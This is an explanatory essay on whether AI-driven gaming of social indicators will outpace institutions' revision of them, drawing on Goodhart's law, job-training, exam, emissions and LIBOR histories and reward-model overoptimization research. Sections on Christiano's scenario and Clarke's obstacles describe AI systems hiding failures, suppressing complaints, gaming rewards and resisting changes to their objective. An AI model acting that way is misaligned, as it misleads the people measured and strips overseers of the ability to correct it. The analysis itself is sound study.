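# AI optimization of social indicators and the pace of metric revision

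## What would it mean for AI to outrun metric revision?

Governments, companies and universities rely on indicators, which are numbers for judging a social condition or an organisation's performance. Examples include a country's unemployment rate, a hospital's waiting times, a school's exam results and a scientist's publication count. Indicators let outsiders compare places and years, but they also give the people being judged a reason to improve the number by whatever means are easiest. Institutions have long responded by changing the indicators they use. Some researchers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will make indicators unreliable faster than institutions can change them. Others reply that institutions can also use AI to revise indicators faster than before.

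### Indicators, proxies and targets

Take school exams. An education ministry wants children to learn, but nobody can observe learning directly across a million pupils, so the ministry sets a test. The test score is a proxy: something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Once the ministry judges schools by their average score, that average is an indicator. Once it attaches money, jobs or the threat of closure to the average, the indicator has become a target. (The word also covers an indicator that engineers give an AI system as its objective.)

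A school can raise its score by teaching better or by gaming, which means raising an indicator in ways that do not advance the goal it stands for. Test scores measure ability well, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), but become less useful the more people "teach to the test", a mild form of gaming. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe a cruder form: scandals in at least six American states in which teachers and principals altered pupils' scores, after education policy had come to judge teachers mainly by test results. Honest teachers could suffer, because a class that arrived with inflated marks appeared to get worse under them.

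The ministry can respond by writing new questions, sending in outside invigilators, adding coursework or dropping the test. These are all forms of metric revision, which means changing, replacing, auditing or withdrawing an indicator because it no longer tracks its goal.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four ways for a proxy to fail

Two "laws" from the 1970s describe the pattern. One comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by steering measures that had moved in step with it. In most cases, according to Thomas and Uminsky, the relationship broke down. Goodhart concluded in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target,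 it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds a second claim. The more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people put on it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). For example, if a school drops music to drill for the reading test, its score becomes a worse guide to reading, and its pupils lose music. A better test the next year would fix the score but wouldn't help the pupils who have already left.

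Neither law specifies how quickly a regularity collapses. Goodhart's law is satisfied whether the collapse takes twenty years or a week, and the dispute about AI is almost entirely about which to expect.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that are usually called Goodhart's law. The examples, all about height and basketball, come from *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work.

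- Regressional: whoever selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who is a good deal shorter.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to an extreme leads into a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
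- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play basketball well, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: another party, with goals of its own, breaks the link between proxy and goal. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

In the regressional case, the measured score is the true quality plus random noise. If everyone who scores above some threshold is admitted, those admitted are both better and luckier than average, and the higher the threshold, the more luck contributes to their scores. If pupils differ as much in luck on the day as in ability, and both follow a bell curve, then pupils who score 20 points above the average are on average only 10 points above it in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, so a replacement test will have it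 too. It is fairly harmless, though, because a ministry that knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

The other mechanisms call for different repairs. Extremal failure can occur without any cheating, when a search goes beyond the data used to choose the proxy. Repairing causal failure requires a better understanding of what produces the score. The language of a race fits the adversarial case best, because the opponent reads each revision and responds to it, and a repair may last only until the opponent finds a way around it.

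### Whose AI is raising the number?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the regulator, who chooses the metric, from the agents the regulator wants to influence. They classify the same act differently depending on who does it. A teacher who changes grades produces a causal failure when acting as the regulator, but an adversarial failure when answering to someone else. AI can work for the regulator or for the agents, and the obstacles to revising the metric depend on which of them it works for.

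Suppose first that schools, firms or agencies use AI to raise the scores they are measured by. Online platforms already face a version of this. Thomas and Uminsky describe marketplaces that supply fake clicks, reviews and followers to push content up a ranking. The platform has to notice the manipulation, devise a measure that resists it and put that measure into use, while the people who benefited from the old ranking study the new one. Incentives can also make the original problem worse. The cobra effect is named after a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

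An institution may also set its own AI to raise the indicator. Google used hours of viewing as a proxy for how happy people were with YouTube, reasoning that satisfied viewers watch more. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. This required no cheating by outsiders. Unlike a ministry facing ten thousand schools, Google owned the optimizer and could change its objective directly.

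For a single firm with a single algorithm, that is probably a much easier position. The best-known argument for pessimism is about whole societies that run this way.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. If he wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that produce the vote. If he wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, he can't use trial and error, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. The same distinction applies to reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and to raising reported life satisfaction and helping someone live well. People already find the easily measured goal easier to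 pursue, and Christiano argues that machine learning increases this advantage because it can try a huge number of strategies.

Societies will want to use this power, so they will create proxies for what they care about and use AI to optimize them. Over time the proxies diverge from the goals. In his law enforcement example, the system at first reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security by policing well. Eventually it does so by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security.

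In Christiano's scenario, people for a while recognise such problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions against manipulation. Then the system grows too complex for human reasoning to repair directly, and the repair work comes to depend on trial and error, so it too pursues something easily measured. In the end, large attempts at a fix meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while and the official numbers will look good.

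He offers this as a scenario, without dates or measurements. It assumes that people fail to solve what he calls intent alignment, roughly the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the comments under the post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Christiano's argument depends mostly on the step from repairable to unrepairable, which readers questioned. Carl Shulman replied that the middle stage is unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-maximising manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse such things would go on to lose nearly everything. On that view, institutions are unlikely to stay one step behind their indicators for long either way. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, pointed out that a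 system that learns by trial and error has to make its errors in public. An AI told to cut the crime rate might make crime report forms longer, and people would soon see why reports had fallen. It would need many such corrections before it found a method that nobody noticed, and each would teach the institution something. This is a good objection to half of Christiano's opening example, but it is weaker against the other half, where the system searches a model of the people it is dealing with and can discard the obvious tricks before trying any of them.

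Another question is why an institution that still could change the objective would fail to. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, collects five obstacles, and only the last involves any resistance by the AI:

- Short-term incentives. A police chief who stops using a flawed predictive system may see reported crime rise and his career suffer, and a firm that gives up a profitable proxy loses ground to firms that keep it.
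- Regulatory capture. People who gain from the optimization lobby against limits on it.
- Ambiguity. Defenders of the system can point to clear figures, all improving, where critics may have only a vague sense that something is off.
- Dependency. Once AI does most of the work of doctors, lawyers or managers, few people keep the skills to take over from it.
- Opposition. Changing the objective lowers the score under the present one, so a system that optimizes that score has a reason to prevent the change. Even a narrow system could do so in small ways: an AI police service told to minimise the day's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't file any.

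Clarke finds precedents for these obstacles in climate policy, the spread of agriculture and the colonisation of New Zealand, but calls this reasoning far from decisive. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, considered dependency and opposition the most important obstacles. He also questioned Clarke's suggestion that tampering by machines would be harder to detect than tampering by people. Shah argued that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human minds, so replacing individual officials with AI need not make an institution more opaque, although replacing the entire institution with one system might. Clarke largely agreed, but doubted that competition would leave institutions divided in the old way that made them easy to understand.

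### The premises

Christiano's scenario bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately. Spelled out for both kinds of situation, the argument that AI will outrun metric revision goes like this:

1. AI adds optimization power, which is how thoroughly an actor can search for actions that raise a given score.
2. AI adds speed. It adapts to a new indicator sooner than people do, a worry that the security technologist Bruce Schneier has raised about rules in general.
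3. AI adds correlated behaviour: many agents act alike, for instance because they run the same or similar models, and so find the same weakness together.
4. AI adds reach into measurement. It can affect the surveys, sensors, records or judgements from which the indicator comes.
5. Metric revision does not speed up enough to make up for this.
6. So indicators are uninformative most of the time.

Optimization power has the longest history in the literature. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they consider AI an especially critical case. Thomas and Uminsky add that training a deep-learning model means optimizing a measure, which necessarily makes the measure a target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends the point to AI systems that game their own rewards, and argues that such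 failures become more likely and more severe as capability grows. These arguments from the structure of the problem establish the direction of the effect, but not how much faster a given exam or waiting-time figure will fail.

Power, speed, correlation and reach are largely alternatives, since any one of them could shorten an indicator's useful life without the others. But the conclusion that AI outruns metric revision depends on revision being slow. Institutions have long replaced gamed indicators, and if they can do so faster as gaming gets faster, the conclusion can be false even if everything else on the list is true.

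Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the most developed recent case that checking will not keep up. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. As a result, machines can do a growing amount of work that people cannot afford to check. They argue that in this unchecked work, AI will satisfy the measurable proxy and violate the unmeasured intent. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

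This supports slow revision only insofar as human time sets the cost of verification, which Catalini and colleagues assume at the start of their model. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) also treats the drift towards proxies, in this case in scientific publishing, as dependent on the cost of verification, but says AI could fundamentally change that cost. Catalini and colleagues do not think the bad outcome is inevitable either, and want investment in verification to grow along with what AI can do.

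### A simple model of the race

Two durations make the argument more exact. Gaming time, *G*, runs from the introduction of an indicator until gaming has made it uninformative. Revision lag, *L*, runs from that point until a replacement is in force, and so includes the time it takes anyone to notice, the time it takes to agree on a new indicator and the time it takes to introduce it. If the cycle then repeats, the indicator in use is informative for this share of the time:

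*G* / (*G* + *L*)

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Gaming time | Revision lag | Share of time informative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 50% |
| 3 months | 3 years | about 8% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 20% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 50% |

If gaming time falls from three years to three months and nothing else changes, the share of time the metric is informative drops from a half to about a twelfth. To restore it, the institution must cut its revision lag to three months as well. The share depends only on the ratio of the two durations, so AI could make gaming twelve times as fast without lowering it if AI also made revision twelve times as fast. A metric is uninformative most of the time when its revision lag is longer than its gaming time.

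The effect of faster gaming depends on the starting point. If an indicator lasts twelve years before gaming ruins it and the institution then takes a year to replace it, it is informative 92% of the time. The same twelvefold acceleration of gaming, with no improvement in revision, reduces that to 50%. A general claim that AI will outrun revision therefore needs more support than evidence that gaming speeds up, because indicators differ in how much acceleration they can withstand, and some can't withstand any.

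Parts of the lag also respond differently to AI. Software may find evidence of gaming within days, but a ministry may still have to consult schools, publish the new syllabus and wait for a cohort to study it. If those steps take two of the original three years and AI cuts the remaining year to zero, the share in the three-month case rises only from 8% to 11%. Where AI affects the measurement itself, gaming could take longer to notice.

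The formula's simplifications can make it too optimistic in some respects and too pessimistic in others. It treats an indicator as fully informative until it suddenly becomes useless, but real indicators decay gradually. Thomas and Uminsky report that official figures in England in the 2000s showed 90% of emergency patients being seen within four hours, while only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. A figure that is 21 points too high still has some use to a minister, particularly if the error stays about the same from year to year. The formula also assumes that an institution starts replacing an indicator only after it has failed. An institution that prepared a replacement in advance and switched early would have no lag, but it would have to keep inventing good indicators as fast as others learned to game them.

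Finally, the model assumes that each new indicator takes as long to game as the first. If AI systems carry over what they learned from the last indicator, gaming time shrinks with every revision, and an institution with a constant lag falls further behind each time. But each replacement lasts longer than the one before if institutions carry over more knowledge than the gamers do.

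## How have institutions revised gamed indicators in the past?

The argument that AI will not outrun metric revision starts from history, but few records of indicators being gamed and revised include usable dates. One exception is *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003), which follows an American job-training programme through about twenty years of changing indicators.

### Twenty years of job-training measures

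In 1982 the US Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which funded training for poor people and others who had serious difficulty finding work. More than 620 local centres ran the programme, with considerable freedom to choose whom to admit and how to train them. The federal Department of Labor gave the centres indicators instead of detailed rules, and paid them extra if they did well on them. The Act defined the goal as the return on investment in "human capital". For a single trainee, this means how much more she earns over her working life than she would have without the training.

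Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the training, and estimating it reliably requires an experiment that offers training to some randomly chosen applicants and not to others. One such experiment covered only 16 of the centres, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. The department needed figures every year, so it used proxies. The most important was the share of trainees who had a job on the day of their "termination", the programme's term for when the centre closed their file. The department adjusted each centre's standard for the local job market and the people the centre served, and a centre that beat its standard could earn a bonus.

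In 1987 the average bonus was a modest 7% of a centre's budget, although the largest came to almost 60%, according to *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011). Centres had to spend at least 70% of the money on training, and there is little evidence that managers paid themselves much of the rest. Managers had other reasons to want the bonuses, including a bigger budget, professional recognition and good figures for the mayors who oversaw many of the centres, so the gaming that followed didn't need large personal rewards.

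The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA) preceded the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). In CETA's last years, the US Department of Labor tested the kind of indicator it later used under JTPA, but without tying money to the results. Centres could choose when to close a file, so they could leave it open if the trainee had not found work. Some files stayed open for two or three years after the trainee's last contact with the programme. For JTPA, the department therefore told centres to close the file of anyone who had received no training for 90 days. It allowed the 90 days to give caseworkers some time to find people jobs.

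Centres learned to use the 90 days. Courty and Marschke found that they closed files, on average, in exactly the pattern that would maximise the score:

- If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre closed her file that day, since people in this programme often lost jobs soon after getting them.
- If she had no job, the centre waited and closed the file as soon as she found one.
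- If she still had no job after 90 days, the centre closed the file because it had to.

Had the centres closed every file on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

Some of this waiting could have been good service, because a caseworker with an open file may still be helping. Courty and Marschke reject that explanation, partly because of what happened at the end of the financial year, when a typical centre had a stock of unemployed trainees whose files it could close either then or in the following year. If its standard was 64% and it stood at 65%, closing those files immediately might cost it the bonus, so it did better to wait. For a centre at 80% or 40%, closing them was unlikely to affect the bonus, and doing so kept them out of the next year's results. Centres did behave roughly like this, and it is hard to see how an unemployed trainee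 benefits from having the centre's average decide when her file closes. The centres that timed closures this way the most also produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke take this as a sign that tracking closing dates diverted resources from training.

In 1990 the department changed the indicators again. Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, seemed to show that centres were concentrating on placing trainees in jobs quickly, with no long-term effect on their skills. The department replaced the termination-day measures with follow-up measures of trainees' work and earnings in the three months after termination. It also phased out a cost measure, which divided a centre's spending by the number of trainees who had jobs at termination. A centre's budget was fixed, so the only way to improve this ratio was to get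 more people into work by that day. The department had wanted the cost measure to reward efficiency but found that it discouraged longer training.

A three-month window ought to be harder to game than a single day, because a lucky week counts for less. In early 1994 Courty and Marschke asked 16 centres how they had responded to the new indicator. Thirteen took part, and nine of the eleven that answered the questions about follow-up said their caseworkers now kept track of trainees until the follow-up period ended. One centre phoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Another phoned in week 10 and pressed anyone who was out of work to find a job by week 13. Others helped with childcare, transport or clothes, or urged employers to be patient. The centres stopped contacting trainees after week 13. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but Courty and Marschke suspect that the new indicator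 may only have shifted the centres' attention to three months later.

Critics had warned at the start of JTPA that centres would select applicants who were likely to find work anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming, and researchers were publishing evidence of it by 1993. But the indicators did not change much again until 2000, when the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which Congress had passed in 1998, replaced JTPA. WIA introduced a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after the programme, lengthened the follow-up from three months to six, and added surveys of trainees' and employers' satisfaction. The earnings comparison had a known flaw, because people tend to sign up for training just after their earnings have fallen, so their earnings would probably recover to some extent even if the training were worthless.

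### Did the department learn?

Courty and Marschke think the revisions helped. Each change dealt with a problem that experience had exposed, and they conclude that gaming strategies "need not persist". After the 90-day rule, for instance, the employment rate was probably a better guide to a centre's work than it had been under CETA, even though centres gamed the rule. This is the sceptics' strongest evidence, because it suggests that an institution can improve its indicators over several rounds of revision even if gaming undoes part of each improvement.

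They also describe the pace as slow, and they can't prove that learning caused the changes. A new political agenda or pressure from lobbyists could also have caused them. They found no evidence for either explanation in the changes they studied, with the partial exception that firms selling classroom training to the centres had lobbied to end the cost measure.

One reason to expect slow revision, apart from bureaucracy, is that data from before an indicator is rewarded can't show whether rewards will distort it. If the department had found, before introducing any rewards, that centres with high employment rates also raised earnings the most, the employment rate would have looked like an excellent proxy. But once the department pays for a high rate, and timing the files is the easiest way to get one, the centres with the highest rates may be those that train people worst. Marschke and Courty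 (2002), in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, used data from a government organisation to test whether an indicator's correlation with the goal changes once it enters the incentive system, and found some evidence that it does. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, developed this into a method for detecting distorted indicators, but the method needs data on the true goal, which agencies usually lack.

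If this is right, the only way to find out how people will game an indicator is to put it into use. An institution can respond to gaming faster, but it can't learn from gaming that hasn't happened yet. The JTPA case partly supports Donald Hobson's point that whoever learns by trial and error makes the errors in public. The centres' tricks did come to light, but only through audits and academic studies. The people who design indicators also work by trial and error.

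### How long teachers take to adapt

The job-training record gives only rough limits on how long it takes people to game an indicator. The three-month follow-up came into use in 1990, and most of the centres that answered the survey had adapted to it by early 1994. School exams provide a more direct measurement. *An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016), by England's exam regulator Ofqual, examined what happened after England changed its GCSEs, the main exams pupils take at about 16, and the AS and A levels that follow. Results plotted over time form a sawtooth because they drop when a new exam arrives, climb as teachers and pupils get used to it, and drop again at the next reform.

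American researchers had described several ways teachers produce this rise in test scores. They can spend more time on whatever the test emphasises, leave out what it omits, or coach pupils in the style of the questions. One of these researchers, Daniel Koretz, gave the example of a vocabulary test, which can sample only a few of the words a person might know. A pupil who has studied mostly the sampled words will get a high score without knowing many more words than before.

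English exam boards adjust for this effect through an approach called comparable outcomes. They set the marks needed for each grade so that a year group with the same earlier test results as its predecessors gets about the same grades. If pupils become better at a particular exam, the mark needed for an A goes up. Grades therefore wouldn't show the improvement, so Ofqual used the grade boundaries as a proxy for performance. It followed more than 1,100 AS and A level units from the 2010 reform, and 450 GCSE units from the 2011 reform, until 2015.

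On average, grade boundaries rose fairly quickly for about three years, then more slowly. Ofqual estimated from simulated mark distributions that, if the boundaries had stayed the same, results would have improved by about 2% a year for the first three years and by 0.5% a year after that.

Easier papers or more generous marking could also have pushed the boundaries up. To check, Ofqual gave examiners in four subjects packs of three exam scripts from different years and asked them to rank the scripts by quality, allowing for the difficulty of the paper. Their rankings mostly matched how the boundaries had moved. The main exception was geography, where the boundaries fell overall while the examiners thought the work had improved.

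Three years is a reasonable estimate of how long a national school system needs to get used to a new exam, and earlier studies suggest two to four. Ofqual could not separate familiarity with the test from real learning, so some of the early gain may come from better teaching, and the estimate isn't quite a measure of how long gaming takes. The exams also remained informative. A drift of 2% a year is small, and Ofqual has more confidence in improvements after the third year, when teachers and pupils already know the exam, than in earlier ones.

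Frequent revision therefore has a drawback, because each new exam starts another period in which part of any improvement is just adaptation to the exam. If a ministry replaced its exams every three years to stay ahead of teachers, comparisons between year groups would always be at their least reliable. Faster revision may still be worth it where gaming is severe, but for a mild problem like this one it could easily do more harm than good.

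The annual adjustment of grade boundaries suggests a better way to revise an indicator quickly. The correction is routine, so nobody has to prove that teachers are gaming the exam or write a new one. Correction was much slower before 2010, when exam boards began to apply the approach strictly. The share of A grades at A level rose every year from 1996 to 2009 with no meaningful gain in international tests, although this was likely because examiners tended to choose the more lenient boundary, not because schools were gaming the exam. The drawback of the method is that it holds the share of pupils with top grades roughly constant, so that share is now little guide to whether pupils as a whole are learning more.

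### Why indicators run down anyway

Gaming is only one reason to replace an indicator. In 1994 the organisational researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that indicators tend to lose their value with use, and they identified four processes behind this. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, summarise them:

- Positive learning: people really do get better at the work, until nearly everyone scores well and the indicator no longer picks out the bad performers.
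- Perverse learning: people find out what the indicator covers and manipulate it. Britain's National Health Service agreed that no patient should wait more than two years for an operation. The clock started at the first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed the consultation. The recorded wait fell, and patients waited as long as before.
- Selection: better performers replace the poor ones, and those who remain all score about the same.
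- Suppression: people ignore differences in performance that do exist.

Only perverse learning is gaming in the sense used here. *The running down of performance measures* (Meyer, 2003) explains that the common result is that scores bunch together, whether or not the work has improved. When everyone scores the same, managers can't use the indicator to distinguish good work from bad, so they have to keep examining and replenishing their indicators.

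Sometimes an indicator fails because the conditions it measures have changed. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe how the share of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell while the police were arresting more people and the courts were punishing more of them. Crime had become more violent, and the police were arresting more offenders in groups, which lowered the number of crimes per offender. The researchers who studied the decline concluded that it reflected a problem with the indicator rather than poor police performance.

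So a long list of replaced indicators is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. Some replacements successfully countered gaming, but others retired an indicator that was no longer needed or no longer fitted the facts. An institution can be good at replacing outdated indicators, when nobody is trying to defeat the revision, and still be poor at revising indicators that people are gaming.

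Meyer and Gupta advised using several uncorrelated indicators at once and varying them over time while keeping them comparable. Someone who games one indicator then gains little on the others. Van Thiel and Leeuw add that too many indicators also cause trouble, because people under heavy measurement put their effort into looking efficient.

### Replacing an indicator before it fails

The Department of Labor waited for evidence of gaming before it acted. In *Learning to Game the System*, Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020) argue that an organisation can sometimes do better by acting before such evidence appears. They mention General Electric, which periodically overhauled its evaluation system from the 1970s onwards because it wanted to emphasise different goals, not because employees had learned to game the old one.

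In the model, a firm employs a worker on two tasks, both of which matter. The firm sees the worker's overall output and has a performance measure that responds more to one task than to the other, but neither side knows which. If the worker neglects a task and gets away with it, he learns something that helps him cut corners later. When the firm switches to another measure, that knowledge becomes worthless.

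The best policy depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together. If they value it highly, the threat of losing it keeps the worker honest and the firm never has to change the measure. If they value it very little, no scheme works. In between, if a new measure doesn't cost too much, the firm should replace the measure at random, with the same probability in every period, even though the worker has not gamed it. He then has little reason to look for weaknesses, because he can't count on having time to exploit them.

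The result is different if workers discover a measure's weaknesses just by doing the job long enough. Then it can be best to keep the measure for a fixed time and always replace it when that time is up. Li and colleagues think job training may have been such a case, which would make the department's habit of waiting more sensible than it first appears.

Random early replacement would remove the revision lag, but it relies on two assumptions that JTPA did not meet very well. The firm needs a supply of other usable measures, and what the worker knows about one measure must not help in gaming the next. The training centres could reuse most of what they knew. They had learned under CETA that the date of measurement was what mattered, and this stayed true after each revision because they always knew the date in advance. To address this, Courty and Marschke suggest recording whether trainees have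 jobs on a random day within a long window, much as tax authorities choose returns to audit at random. Centres could not then time their results to a known date, as they could with each new indicator, so they would have to help people stay in work throughout the window.

### Cars, interest rates and national rankings

Job centres and schools can spend far less on improving a number than carmakers, banks and governments can. In three well-known cases involving these wealthier institutions, the revisions were late in somewhat different ways.

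The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was the laboratory test behind the official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide figures for cars sold in the European Union. Its city section dated from 1970. Carmakers learned to prepare cars for the test, for example by pumping up the tyres and taping over gaps in the bodywork, and the rules allowed much of this. By 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had documented a widening gap between emissions in the test and on the road. It estimated that real emissions exceeded official ones by less than 10% in 2001 and by around 40% by the mid-2010s. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later.

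In July 2018, before the new test covered every car, the European Commission reported signs that some carmakers were inflating their WLTP results. The EU planned to define future emission limits as percentage cuts from these early results, so higher results would mean looser limits later. The EU responded with an April 2019 regulation that calculated the cuts from the emissions laboratories had measured instead of the higher values manufacturers were free to declare.

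LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of the interest rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another. Loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it, and the banks' own traders stood to gain or lose from it. British and American authorities later established that traders at Barclays had been asking colleagues since 2005 for estimates that would benefit their trades. Newspapers raised doubts about the rate in 2008, Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million in penalties in 2012, and Britain brought LIBOR under formal regulation in April 2013. Phasing it out took much longer because so many existing contracts referred to it. Most versions ended in December 2021 and the main dollar versions in June 2023.

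The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and soon ranked them. Governments cared a lot about their rank. In 2013 an independent panel advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking, but the Bank kept it. In 2020 the Bank suspended the report after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. A law firm it hired concluded in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior officials, one of whom rejected the finding. The Bank withdrew the index that month and published the first edition of a successor, *Business Ready*, in October 2024. Faster revision would not have fixed the problem, because the institution in charge of revising the indicator was also one of the parties manipulating it.

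The table below lists the dates. The lag shown starts in the year someone exposed the gaming, because nobody can date the moment an indicator became useless. The revision lag defined earlier is longer, since it also includes the time before anyone notices.

| Indicator | Gaming found | Revision in force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at termination, with no deadline (CETA) | Before JTPA | 90-day rule, from the start of JTPA | Unknown |
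| Jobs at termination, with the 90-day rule (JTPA) | By 1990 | Follow-up measures, 1990 | Unknown, but less than 8 years |
| Job outcomes, inflated by cream-skimming (JTPA) | By 1993 | Before-and-after earnings, 2000 | About 7 years |
| Jobs and earnings over three months (JTPA) | 1994 | Six-month follow-up, 2000 | 6 years |
| GCSE and A level exams | Adaptation over about 3 years from 2010–11 | New grade boundaries every year | Up to 1 year |
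| NEDC car test | By 2013 | WLTP, 2017–2018 | 4 to 5 years |
| Early WLTP results | 2018 | New starting point, 2019 | Under 1 year |
| LIBOR | 2008 | Regulation, 2013; ended 2021–2023 | 5 years; 13 to 15 years |
| *Doing Business* | 2020 | Withdrawn 2021; successor 2024 | 1 year; 4 years |

### Does "always revised" mean "will keep up"?

In cases with known dates, institutions that had to introduce a new indicator took at least four years to do so after the gaming was discovered. Such lags were tolerable because gaming also took years. By the formula in the first section, a seven-year lag leaves an indicator informative 30% of the time if gaming takes three years, but only about 3% of the time if gaming takes three months. So the record supports the sceptics only if lags can become much shorter than they have usually been.

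The record is also a biased sample, because it can include only gaming that someone noticed. JTPA is in the table because auditors caught the gaming, the department responded and two economists obtained the data. Van Thiel and Leeuw warn that people often don't notice the problem until it is too late, since nobody sees a need to intervene while the figures look good. The claim that institutions have always revised gamed indicators therefore covers little more than the ones they caught, and even among those, *Doing Business* went several years without a successor.

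There is also an opposite bias, because scandals attract far more researchers and journalists than an indicator that a competent office adjusts every year. It would be easy to leave General Electric's early overhauls and England's grade boundaries out of a history of gaming. Typical lags might therefore be shorter than those in the table, but it isn't clear which bias is larger.

Even a successful revision comes too late for some people. The six-month follow-up did not help trainees who had spent the 1980s in a programme that favoured quick placement over skills, and WLTP did not compensate drivers whose cars burned far more fuel than the official figures stated. These losses grow with every year of delay, and they are missed if the only test is whether the institution eventually recovered.

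The main limitation of these cases is that gaming suddenly sped up in almost none of them. Teachers, caseworkers and bank traders worked at a human pace throughout, so we can't tell from their cases whether institutions would have responded faster to faster gaming. The closest to a test is WLTP, where signs of gaming appeared within ten months of its introduction and the EU adopted a correction about nine months later. European regulators were presumably paying closer attention because they had just been through the failure of the NEDC and the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which the company was found to have programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. They also had an easy remedy, because the measured values already existed.

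This is only one case, and people did the gaming, but it suggests that much of the usual lag comes from inattention and lack of preparation, which an institution can address. Other delays look harder to remove. The job-training experiment took seven years partly because researchers had to wait for data on trainees' earnings, and LIBOR stayed in use for years after it was discredited because thousands of firms had contracts that depended on it.

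## Does a stronger optimizer do more damage to an indicator?

In experiments, unlike in the historical cases, researchers can vary how hard an AI system searches and see what happens as optimization power grows. The best-known experiments concern the scores that developers use to train chatbots.

### How the score can rise while quality falls

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. They use these comparisons to train a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. The goal is answers that people want, and the score is a proxy for it that becomes a target as soon as this training starts.

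Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to the intended goal as a chatbot is optimized harder for a score. Asking people to judge answers at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model) and treated its judgments as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

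They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers to the same question and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, so a larger *n* means stronger optimization. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot itself is trained to produce higher-scoring answers. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

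For best-of-*n* sampling, a short formula describes the gold score:

gold score = *d* (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the distance between the selected answers and the chatbot's original behaviour. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α sets how quickly true quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the damage builds up. The gain grows in proportion to *d* but the damage grows with *d*², so the damage eventually exceeds the gain. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than with no optimization. Reinforcement learning follows a similar formula, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up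 to 60,000.

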